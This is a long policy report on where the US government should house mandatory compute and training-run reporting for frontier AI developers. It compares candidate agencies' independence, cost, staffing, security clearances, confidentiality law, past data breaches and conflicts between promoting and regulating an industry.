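The administration had reasons for pushing the NRC. Reactor developers had complained for years about slow and expensive reviews, and in 2024 Congress passed a bipartisan law directing the agency to work faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety review of a new reactor in Wyoming, which took about 18 months instead of the planned 27. The faster review does not show that the staff overlooked anything. But an engineer who found a serious problem would now have to report it to commissioners who knew what had happened to Hanson. The NRC's size, expertise and fee income had not protected him.

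The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is much smaller and closer to the kind of "investigative and informative" body that *Slaughter* might still protect. It examines whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy, then reports to Congress and the president. It writes no binding rules and must ask the attorney general to subpoena private companies on its behalf.

The board began inside the White House, where officials heavily edited its first report. Congress made it independent in 2007, but it then had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, because presidents were slow to nominate people and the Senate was slow to confirm them. It lacked a quorum again from January 2017 to October 2018. In January 2025 Trump fired its three Democratic members, including Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. That left one Republican, two members short of a quorum, which the board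 still lacked at the end of the year. By then it had been unable to act formally for about 40% of the 18 years since its independence took effect.

The law that created the board does not say when a president may fire its members, so the board's experience is not a clean test of legal protection against firing. It is better evidence of how hard it is to keep seats filled on a small commission. Few senators lose votes by leaving a seat empty, and presidents have little reason to fill seats on a body that exists to question their own agencies. An AI commission might have fewer vacancies, since companies would want somebody in charge to answer their questions.

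A statute could limit the damage from vacancies by making the duty to report apply automatically from a fixed date and letting senior staff demand missing reports without a vote. The commission would then need a quorum only to change the rules or settle a penalty.

### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

The CFPB is a fairly favorable comparison because it inherited staff and rules from existing agencies. President Obama signed the law creating it on July 21, 2010, and it received its main powers a year later. Senate Republicans refused to confirm any director unless Congress first changed the bureau's structure. Obama appointed a director in January 2012 while the Senate was away, and the Senate did not confirm that director until July 2013. The bureau brought its first public enforcement case, against the bank Capital One, almost exactly two years after Obama signed the law.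 By then it was a large organization, with spending of about $123 million in fiscal year 2011 and $300 million in fiscal year 2012.

A smaller body can start sooner. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on July 30, 2002. The SEC declared it ready for work in April 2003, just under nine months later, and it began inspecting the four largest audit firms that year. A compute reporting agency would also have a few large companies to watch, so the PCAOB is probably the closer comparison.

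If Congress passed a law in July 2027, a new AI agency moving at the PCAOB's pace might therefore open in April 2028. At the CFPB's pace, it would get its powers in July 2028 and bring its first case a year later. After the law passed, the developer in the earlier example could complete 11 consecutive 24-day runs by April 2028 and about 30 by the first case.

This delay is a serious drawback, but an existing agency might be slow too. BIS sent out its survey in 88 days, but CISA has spent more than four years on its incident reporting rule. Congress could also let an existing agency collect simple reports until the new one opened.

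A new agency's cost would be modest. A commission with 60 staff, including 15 AI engineers, might cost about $25 million a year at ordinary federal salaries. This rough estimate assumes $270,000 for each engineer and $250,000 for each other employee, including benefits, plus $10 million for secure offices and networks. If the engineers cost $1 million each, the total would be about $36 million. Even that is 3.6% of the $1 billion that a company must have spent on AI to count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

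A more reliable source of money would not guarantee that the agency could spend it. The CFPB draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, so Congress cannot cut off its funding through the annual budget. But in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, announced that the bureau would not take its next payment. He also tried to dismiss most of the staff.

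### Pay and the industry's own experts

Most federal experts are on the General Schedule, a pay scale capped at about $197,000 in 2026. Congress has let the SEC, the CFPB and other financial regulators pay more, and it could do the same for an AI agency. Higher pay would help the agency hire lawyers, auditors and security specialists.

The gap is much wider for AI engineers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for good ones. Thomas, who once worked in the White House budget office, doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. That doubt seems justified, since the agency's engineers would earn more than twice the president's $400,000 salary.

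A new agency would probably have to recruit people willing to accept lower pay for a few years. Most would come from the companies filing the reports, so the agency would face the same conflicts of interest as the proposed National AI Laboratory. With 15 engineers, it could usually assign each report to someone who hadn't worked for the company that filed it, but with only three it might have nobody suitable.

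A small agency could also come to rely on companies for its methods. If only the developers knew how much computing a new training technique needed, officials would have to ask them what was normal before judging whether a reported figure was unusual. To build expertise outside the companies, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, former officials now at the Council on Foreign Relations and the Brookings Institution, suggests scholarships in return for public service and conflict-of-interest rules that would make testing AI a career of its own. The scholarships would help more in the 2030s than in the agency's first year.

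### The case for a new agency

Every existing candidate agency would have to fit the reports around its existing work. BIS decides chip licenses, DOE runs Genesis, and CISA deals with hundreds of thousands of infrastructure operators. A new agency would have one job, and Congress could judge it on whether it knew about the country's large training runs. It also would not need developers' help with another program. Congress could choose its powers, security and pay to suit the task.

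Bipartisan membership might help even if commissioners have no legal protection from removal. A minority commissioner can read the same reports as the chair, publish a dissent and warn Congress if the agency ignores a false filing. A president can fire that commissioner, but the firing would be public. When the White House removed CAISI's director after four days, no other leader at the center had the standing to explain or criticize the decision. This seems to be the best remaining argument for a commission, though it depends on presidents filling the minority seats.

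The idea has fewer advocates than it did in 2023, when Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent oversight body and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress he favored creating a new licensing agency. OpenAI now wants to build on CAISI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But the FAA is part of the Transportation Department, so he is proposing a specialized regulator, but not necessarily an independent one.

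Thomas calls a new independent agency "the cleanest slate" but also the hardest option to get through Congress, and thinks it could take years to set up. He argues that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another, because the president can now dismiss the leaders of all of them. He slightly overstates this, since Senate confirmation and minority-party members would still make interference more visible. But these advantages are fairly small, and Congress could get some of them by putting a Senate-confirmed official and a public advisory board in an existing department.

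### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different way to get expertise and independence. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation that oversees stockbrokers. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the AI version running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

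The body would get most of its money from industry, so it could pay market salaries and rent computers for large tests. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

Hassabis does not mention reports on compute or training runs. His plan defines frontier models by their benchmark scores, so that definition could not be used to require notice before a training run. He suggests that the body might coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough. It would then need to know who was training what, so some form of compute reporting would be hard to avoid.

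Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Treasury Secretary Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator under the SEC, and the administration circulated a draft executive order. The order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

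Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to set up a body themselves, without government oversight. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would set standards for model tests, incident reports and outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its enforcement powers remain unsettled, as Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

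#### Could it compel reports?

FINRA has no subpoena power, but it can demand records and testimony from its members and can fine, suspend or expel a firm that refuses. These threats work because federal law requires most brokers to belong, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes membership as practically indispensable for most brokers.

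The three developers' own body could require reports only from its members, through their membership contracts. A developer that disliked the requirement could leave and continue training.

Thomas suggests the president could encourage developers to join the body before Congress acts. The Defense Production Act could protect their cooperation from antitrust suits, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed the body's standards. A compulsory scheme would still need a statute. Thomas's version would cover any company with a model trained with 10^26 operations or more.

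Thomas's plan to fund the body with a levy would be unusually helpful for compute reporting. Companies that provide computing power would pay a percentage of compute spending, so the body would need to know how much computing each cloud company sold. With the right details, those records could also help check what developers reported.

Even with a statute, courts might rule against a FINRA-like regulator for AI. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officials who wield executive power, but FINRA's staff are private employees. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is therefore unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group that has made this argument in court.

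FINRA is still operating, so Morgan's conclusion is not settled law. But a federal appeals court gave part of the concern some support in 2024, when it held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body would face less legal risk if it only received and checked reports, while a federal agency approved its rules and imposed the penalties.

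Supervision by a federal agency would also reduce the body's independence. Thomas argues that the president could not fire its private board, but the president could fire the officials who supervise it. In July 2025, for example, the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. The AI body's board members would be somewhat safer, because the SEC appoints the PCAOB's board, whereas under Thomas's plan only the AI body's own board could remove its members. But they would still need a federal agency to approve their budget and rules.

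Industry money creates another problem, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers were the companies they rated. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by having 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but opposes replacing public oversight with them. Bias may be less of a danger in counting operations than in judging safety, but governors from one developer should not see another developer's training plans.

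Checking the count would also be difficult. FINRA cannot compel outsiders to answer, and an AI body would likewise be unable to compel chip sellers and utilities. A federal supervisor would have to demand their records, so Congress would still need to choose an agency. Thomas would move CAISI's testing staff out of NIST to form the core of a new supervisor, which could stay in the Commerce Department.

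## Which agency could keep the reports secret?

DOE has the strongest system of any candidate for protecting classified information. But most compute reports would be unclassified company data, and since 2023 hackers have broken into systems at the Commerce Department, DHS and DOE. Congress could give the reports the same legal protection at any of these agencies, so the most important differences are in staff, buildings and computer security.

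### What a thief would learn

Suppose the developer with 120,000 chips told the government on April 15 about a 24-day run starting on May 1. A competitor who saw the notice would learn the run's size and its expected end date about 40 days in advance. That could help the competitor time its own release or decide how much computing power to buy.

A foreign intelligence service could do more with the full report. It could use the cluster's location to guess which employees to recruit, the end date to learn when the finished weights could be stolen, and the security section to learn how they were defended. BIS's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register also sought test results on biological weapons, software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself. If a result described a prompt that defeated the safeguards, anyone with access to the model could use it until the developer fixed the weakness.

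Some of this information loses its value quickly. The start date hardly matters after the model's release, and a data center of this size is hard to hide. Descriptions of a company's defenses, however, may stay useful to a thief for years. The agency could therefore inspect the security plan at the company's offices and keep only a short record of what it found. Anyone who stole the agency's files would then learn less, but the agency would also have less to consult if someone later stole the model's weights.

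### Trade secrets and classified information

A trade secret is business information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Classified information is information that the government owns or controls and that an authorized official has decided could damage national security if disclosed. The classification levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

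A developer cannot classify its own training plans, which would normally remain trade secrets after the developer sent them to an agency. The agency might classify its own analysis, for example if it compared a training run with intelligence about a Chinese laboratory. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something new. A list of the country's largest clusters and their weak points might well qualify.

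Nuclear weapons information is classified differently. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which DOE administers, facts about weapon design are "Restricted Data" from the moment they exist, even if no official has decided to classify them. If a red-team test drew such a fact out of a model, the developer could break the law by putting it in an ordinary email. The courts have never fully settled how far this rule applies to private work.

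Reading trade secrets doesn't require a security clearance, so a new office could start work on most reports with uncleared staff. But it would need cleared staff to compare those reports with intelligence or to discuss a specific foreign threat.

### Clearances, rooms and networks

Before granting a personnel clearance, the government investigates a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct to decide whether to trust them with secrets. Normally only citizens can get a clearance, which rules out many AI engineers. A cleared employee also needs a work-related reason to see a particular document.

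The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out most clearance investigations. Its Top Secret cases took an average of 243 days in 2026, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision, according to the news site ClearanceJobs. A DCSA official presented these averages to a committee on contractor security, so the wait for federal employees may differ. If an AI engineer applied for clearance on the day a new office opened and waited 243 days, a developer could complete ten 24-day training runs before the engineer was cleared.

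The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a much shorter time for high-risk jobs, including those that need Top Secret clearance. Investigations took 60 days, down from 157, but this figure counts only the fastest 90% of cases. As a rough comparison, if the 97-day average covered the same people, the slowest 10% would average about 430 days. Researchers who have worked abroad or have close relatives there would probably be among the slow cases.

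The backlog has also grown again. DCSA had about 117,000 pending cases at the end of 2025, 56% fewer than in January of that year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026). The number fell to 98,000 in January 2026, then rose above 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. The council attributes the increase to a surge in agency requests and to automated alerts about people who already hold clearances. A new AI office's requests would join this queue behind those from the military and other agencies.

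The office could avoid some of the delay by hiring people who already have clearances, since transferring a clearance between Pentagon organizations takes only a day or two. It could also have new hires work on unclassified reports while they wait for a final decision. About 80% of the workers whom agencies vet start before that decision, although only about half the agencies supplied data for that estimate. However, the people who are easiest to clear are unlikely to be the ones who know the most about training models.

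To discuss the most sensitive intelligence, the office would need a secure room with soundproofing, alarms, controlled entry and no personal phones. Security officials must approve the room, and building one can take a year or more. Classified documents also need their own computer networks, separate from the public internet, and officials must accredit each system before anyone uses it.

Companies need a facility clearance to hold classified information for the government. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks a company's owners, senior managers and security before granting one. A developer without this clearance could submit trade secrets to the agency collecting the reports but might be unable to store a classified reply. A contractor-run National AI Laboratory would need a facility clearance too.

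### What the candidates already have

DOE grants its own clearances, L and Q, which are roughly equivalent to Secret and Top Secret and also cover Restricted Data. It relies largely on DCSA for the investigations, so it cannot avoid DCSA's queue entirely, but it makes the final decisions. The department also has an intelligence office and many secure rooms and classified computers.

DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis is part of the U.S. intelligence community, and the department has a Secret-level network that reaches state and local offices. DHS can also sponsor clearances for people at infrastructure companies, which would let it brief a developer's security chief on a classified threat. The intelligence office's future staffing is uncertain. In 2025 DHS planned to cut it from about 1,000 people to 275, then paused the plan after police groups and others objected.

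BIS uses intelligence when it reviews export licenses, but other agencies have trouble seeing its information. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS handles applications on an unclassified system and sends them to other departments through a classified one that the Pentagon runs. It keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a separate Secret-level website, which only a limited number of Pentagon and DOE staff can open. DOE officials told GAO that they did not always know such a report existed. Reviewing agencies sometimes recommended denying a license just to start a dispute, because BIS then had to share more information.

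A compute program at BIS could have the same trouble if it needed a DOE expert to read part of a developer's report. The Commerce Department agreed to improve access, but the GAO noted that the Pentagon would have to make some of the changes.

CAISI already works with the NSA, which has far more secure space and cleared staff. Some officials want to route model testing through the NSA, while others told Gold that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. The second group has a point, because if the NSA moved the reports onto its classified networks, uncleared engineers at CAISI could not read them there, and officials might be unable to discuss their analysis with the companies that filed the reports. The number of CAISI employees with clearances is not public.

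A new independent agency would start without secure rooms, secure networks or cleared employees. It could borrow them from another department until it had its own, but that department would then control part of its daily work. A new office in Commerce would have an easier start, though it would depend on Commerce's existing computer security.

### Which laws would protect the reports?

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The act applies in every department, but it does not clearly cover employees of the contractors that run most of DOE's laboratories. It also would not bind the staff of a private standards body like the one Hassabis proposed. A law that sent reports to those laboratories or to such a body should extend the penalty to the contractor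 employees or the body's staff.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but agencies can withhold records that fall under one of nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An agency that relies on Exemption 4 may have to show in court that the company actually keeps the information private and that disclosure would cause harm. Exemption 3 is more predictable because it covers records that another statute specifically requires the agency to withhold.

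Several laws that the candidates use have their own confidentiality clauses:

| Law | Information protected | Main exception | What the protection attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Company secrets that officials learn at work | Another law authorizes disclosure | Federal employees in any agency |
| FOIA Exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business data | The information fails the legal tests | Records at any agency under FOIA |
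| Defense Production Act | Survey answers | The president finds secrecy contrary to the national defense | The statute |
| Export control law | License applications and related data | The Secretary finds release in the national interest | The statute |
| CIRCIA | Cyber incident reports | Agencies may use them for listed security purposes | The statute |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (proposed) | Information that developers give CAISI | The developer consents | CAISI's director |

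Only the proposed act ties the protection of reports to a particular office. BIS could not apply the export clause to compute reports it collected under a new law, and CISA could not apply CIRCIA's protection to them. BIS planned to keep everything developers sent it under the Defense Production Act confidential, but that promise depended on the act. A compute law would be better without the president's power to lift that protection, because developers already fear that their reports could provoke political decisions.

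The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would exempt companies' information from FOIA and forbid CAISI to publish it without their consent. It would also stop any federal, state or local government from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. That restriction suits voluntary testing, but in a reporting law it could prevent an agency from penalizing a developer for a false report. The whole section would expire after five years, and it includes no provision for protecting the files CAISI had already collected.

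Congress could write a better confidentiality clause for any candidate agency, one that places the reports under FOIA Exemption 3, limits who may receive them, and permanently protects old files. Legal protection is therefore a poor reason to choose one agency over another. It also does nothing to stop foreign hackers.

### Break-ins and failed tests

#### Commerce

In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials. It got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, among them the official and personal accounts of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group first reached Commerce data on June 6, but Microsoft did not alert the department until June 23.

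The State Department noticed the intrusion first because it had paid for detailed logs and written its own alerts. Commerce could not review what had happened until Microsoft shared some of its records. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from State, but how much they took from Commerce is less clear. The Cyber Safety Review Board put most of the blame on Microsoft, so the theft is weak evidence that Commerce was more careless than other departments. But the hackers also reached BIS accounts, which makes the bureau's later plan for emailed notices harder to defend.

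A test by the department's auditors is stronger evidence against BIS. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes how they posed as intruders already inside three BIS networks. They removed more than 100,000 fake records, including Social Security and passport numbers. BIS discovered the loss four days later, while reviewing the incident. On two networks, it noticed nothing for about nine days, until the auditors deliberately set off an alarm. It never noticed them on the third.

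Some of the weaknesses were basic. The auditors guessed the passwords of 847 of 6,638 accounts, mostly because the help desk had given new users the same default password. After BIS locked the auditors out, they called the help desk, which gave them an administrator's password without checking who they were. Three employees had also stored login details for a classified system on an unclassified network, although those accounts had expired or fallen out of use.

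The BIS licensing system could not restrict employees to their own cases, so a single account could read every file. If BIS stored compute reports there, an employee who used to work for one developer could read its competitors' plans. BIS accepted all 13 of the auditors' recommendations and had started fixing the problems, so its networks may be safer now. But BIS should have to pass a new security test before it asks frontier developers for their security plans.

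#### DHS

In January 2024 hackers entered the system that held filings from CISA's expired chemical plant program. The filings included site security plans, which resemble the security section of a compute report. The hackers may also have reached personal details that companies had submitted to have workers checked for terrorist ties. CISA (2024) told the companies that the intrusion began on January 23 and that the agency found suspicious activity and took the system offline on January 26.

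The hackers got in through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect these devices only four days before the intrusion began. But the system's files were encrypted, the hackers couldn't reach the keys, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had taken data or moved beyond the device. CISA detected the intrusion much faster than BIS did in the auditors' test, though the circumstances were different.

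CISA did not write to the companies until June 20, almost five months after the break-in. It had never collected contact details for the vetted workers, so it asked the companies to notify them voluntarily. Some filings dated from 2007, and the program had lost its legal authority six months before the break-in. A compute law should set a date for deleting old reports and a short deadline for telling companies about a breach.

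#### DOE

In July 2025 hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which organizations use to store and share documents. DOE's press secretary confirmed that the attack reached NNSA (Cyber Daily, *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation*, 2025). Microsoft identified three Chinese groups that had used the flaw from as early as July 7 (Salem, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, 2025), but that does not establish which group entered NNSA.

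An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the hackers who breached NNSA through Microsoft SharePoint were not known to have obtained sensitive or classified information from the agency, but had also reached other parts of DOE (Bloomberg Law, *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, 2025). Hackers also used SharePoint flaws to enter the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American warheads, according to a CSO Online report carried by Slashdot (*Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*).

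In a separate case at the same plant, its operator, Honeywell, settled with DOE in August 2025 over the disclosure of classified information to people without proper authorization (the Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025)). DOE's rules did not prevent the disclosure, but the department pursued the contractor responsible.

DOE's security is weaker on its unclassified computers, where most compute reports would probably start. The secrecy of its weapons programs would not automatically extend to reports stored there. DOE's inspector general issued 33 cybersecurity findings for fiscal year 2025, and 13 repeated problems from earlier years. Managers at two locations rejected nine of the 73 recommendations that followed (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2026). DOE is a very large department, so these totals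 do not show that it is less secure than BIS.

#### A separate system for the reports

These cases do not support a precise ranking, because auditors examined BIS more closely than hackers tested the other agencies. CAISI has no publicly known breach, but it is small and has existed for only three years. There would be perhaps 60 reports a year, few enough for companies to deliver by hand and for any of the agencies to keep on an encrypted system with no connection to email or the internet. DOE and DHS have more experience with isolated networks than CAISI and could probably set one up sooner. An employee could still copy a report before taking a job with a rival AI company, so the system would also need to limit each person's access and record who opened each report.

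## Can one agency both promote an industry and regulate it?

The Commerce Department helps American companies sell AI abroad, collects money on some chip exports and manages the government's stake in Intel. Most of the relevant bills in Congress would also have it regulate the companies that build frontier models. An agency with both jobs could keep every report secure and still do little with them. Research on agencies with mixed missions supports this concern, but splitting an agency has often fixed less than reformers hoped.

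### Why one goal crowds out another

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, explains why agencies neglect some of their duties. Congress uses budgets and hearings to reward or punish agencies, but it can respond only to what it sees. If work on one goal makes another harder to achieve, and outsiders can measure only one of them well, officials will favor the measurable goal. Biber argues that this happens even when officials want the same things as Congress and are neither lazy nor in league with an industry.

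If one office had to both increase AI exports and find unreported training runs, its export work would be easier to measure. It could report the dollar value of export contracts each year, but nobody would know how many training runs it had missed. Finding none could mean either that every company had complied or that the office had barely looked. The office would also get more credit for promoting exports, because companies notice that help and thank the office for it in front of Congress, while the people who benefit from better oversight are scattered and mostly unaware of it.

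In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) tested whether mixed missions harm agencies' performance. During the George W. Bush administration, the White House budget office graded more than 1,000 federal programs on how well they met their goals, and Carrigan averaged the grades by agency. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest on a 100-point scale, after allowing for their size and political leaning. The sample included only 141 agencies, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. The grades also favored conservative agencies. A difference in leaning like the one between the Labor and Interior departments was worth about 11 points, more than the estimated effect of mixed missions.

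Regulatory programs in mixed agencies averaged 49.0 points, and the other programs there averaged 48.2. This doesn't fit the usual explanation that promotion crowds out regulation, because the regulatory programs should then have scored worse. Mixed agencies seem to do both jobs less well. Carrigan's later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), suggests that these agencies struggle largely because they have to support and restrain the same organizations at once.

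Separation has drawbacks too. Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a mathematical model to show that one agency with competing missions can do better than two if the tasks need close coordination. Whoever checks compute reports will need BIS's knowledge of chip sales, so moving them far from export control would make their work harder, but they need almost nothing from the people who promote exports.

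### Three agencies that Congress or a cabinet secretary reformed

#### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and in 1954 told it to encourage private nuclear power as well as license the plants. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing it of dismissing doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. Carrigan traces the reform to years of such complaints rather than to an accident. The 1973 oil embargo also contributed by making Congress want a larger agency for energy research. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (DOE).

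The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and some of its attitudes. In 1979, about four years after it opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work. So the split did not quickly change how the regulators behaved, but because Congress made it by statute, it has lasted for more than fifty years. (A single mission did not protect the NRC from White House pressure in 2025.)

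#### The Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA began in 1958 with duties to foster civil aviation and keep it safe. In May 1996, a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Years earlier, accident investigators had recommended smoke detectors and fire suppression for such holds, but the FAA had decided the equipment would cost too much. Some FAA staff had wanted to ground the airline that February.

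Congress kept the FAA as one agency, but that October it removed most of the language about promoting aviation from the agency's instructions and made safety the highest priority. Biber points out, though, that the law still requires the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics" alongside safety.

The results are hard to interpret. American airlines became extremely safe over the next two decades, but much of the credit goes to better equipment, training and data. In 2003 the FAA began a program under which it treated airlines as customers, and in 2008 two inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest fly dozens of planes that had missed required checks for cracks. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee blamed both Boeing and weak FAA oversight. The agency had let Boeing employees do much of the certification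 work, partly because it lacked enough experts of its own. New wording in a statute could do little about that, and an AI regulator with three engineers would also be tempted to let the companies it regulates do much of its work.

#### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. Interior had good reasons for combining these jobs in 1982. Two agencies had previously split the offshore work, and according to Carrigan, the House Appropriations Committee blamed that split for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Poor accounting and oil theft were also costing the government several hundred million dollars a year.

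The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing eleven workers and releasing more than four million barrels of oil. Graham and Reilly (2011), co-chairs of the presidential commission on the disaster, told Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* that demand for lease revenue and pressure from industry had often led the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to put revenue and permits ahead of safety. MMS could use some of the lease money to cover its own budget. In its report, the commission wrote that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*).

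Carrigan doubts that combining revenue collection with regulation explains so much. In September 2008, about 69% of MMS's engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana, but only 0.4% of its accounting and budget staff did. More than half of the accountants were in Colorado. The agency's most notorious scandal involved employees of a program in the revenue division who took gifts from oil companies. Inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had also accepted meals and hunting trips, but one inspector explained that almost all of them had worked for the oil companies and had grown up in the same towns, which reorganizing the agency would not have changed. The conflict between leasing and safety is a more convincing explanation, because the employees responsible for them worked closely together.

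Interior announced a split within weeks and completed it in October 2011. One bureau handled leasing, another safety, and a separate office collected the money. More than four years later, the safety bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the disaster and had no clear criteria for choosing between warnings and fines, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016). In another report, GAO blamed much of the bureau's trouble on poor coordination and a lack of commitment from its leaders. 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle* describes a later program of more than 180 actions, after which GAO found that the bureau had met all its criteria for restructuring. The split may have helped by giving the bureau's director one clear job, but the benefit took years of ordinary management to achieve.

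On July 10, 2026, the Department of the Interior's order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merged leasing and safety again but left revenue separate. The department wanted to eliminate duplicate executives and computer systems, and argued that the companies' failures, not the organization of MMS, were the main cause of the disaster. That fairly summarizes the technical findings, since Graham and Reilly traced most of the mistakes to poor management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean. But they also wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term, which Congress never did.

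The order also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, so the official in charge of safety now has an explicit duty to promote drilling. Two days before the order, four Democratic lawmakers wrote to the GAO asking it to examine whether the merger would weaken independent oversight (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, 2026). In August the new agency's acting director was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). It is too early to say whether safety has suffered, but the case shows that a reorganization made by one secretary's order offers little protection, because the next secretary can undo it the same way.

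### How Commerce separated export control from trade promotion

The Commerce Department has been through a similar reform. In the early 1980s its International Trade Administration (ITA) both promoted American exports and decided which ones to block. Critics in Congress and the Pentagon thought an agency that measured its success in exports was letting too much technology reach the Soviet bloc. Senator Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, proposed moving export control out of the department and into a new Office of Strategic Trade. Exporters feared that an agency devoted only to control would refuse too many licenses.

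In 1985 Congress compromised by creating a separate under secretary of commerce for export administration. The new Bureau of Export Administration, renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002, took over the work in October 1987. ITA, with its own under secretary, kept trade promotion.

The separation gave export control its own budget, career staff and Senate-confirmed head. BIS's large fines against American exporters suggest that it developed a culture of enforcement, though we can't know whether ITA would have done the same. Because the under secretary's position is set by statute, a commerce secretary cannot abolish it by order, the way Interior abolished its safety bureau.

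But both under secretaries answer to the secretary of commerce, who settles disputes between them. In a department with tens of thousands of employees, most decisions never reach the secretary, so separate bureaus help with routine cases. They help much less with a penalty against one of the country's largest AI companies, because the secretary would almost certainly hear about it, possibly from the company's chief executive.

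### Commerce's interests in the AI industry

The department's official mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", as quoted in Transformer. Since 2025, the Trump administration has given the department much more specific interests in AI.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered Commerce to create the American AI Exports Program, which ITA launched that October. Groups of companies propose packages for foreign buyers that combine chips, data-center equipment, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy and financing. Many firms that could assemble such a package would also have to file compute reports, or would hold the sales records needed to check them. Exporters must still get any licenses they need from BIS, so the program keeps the old division between promotion and control.

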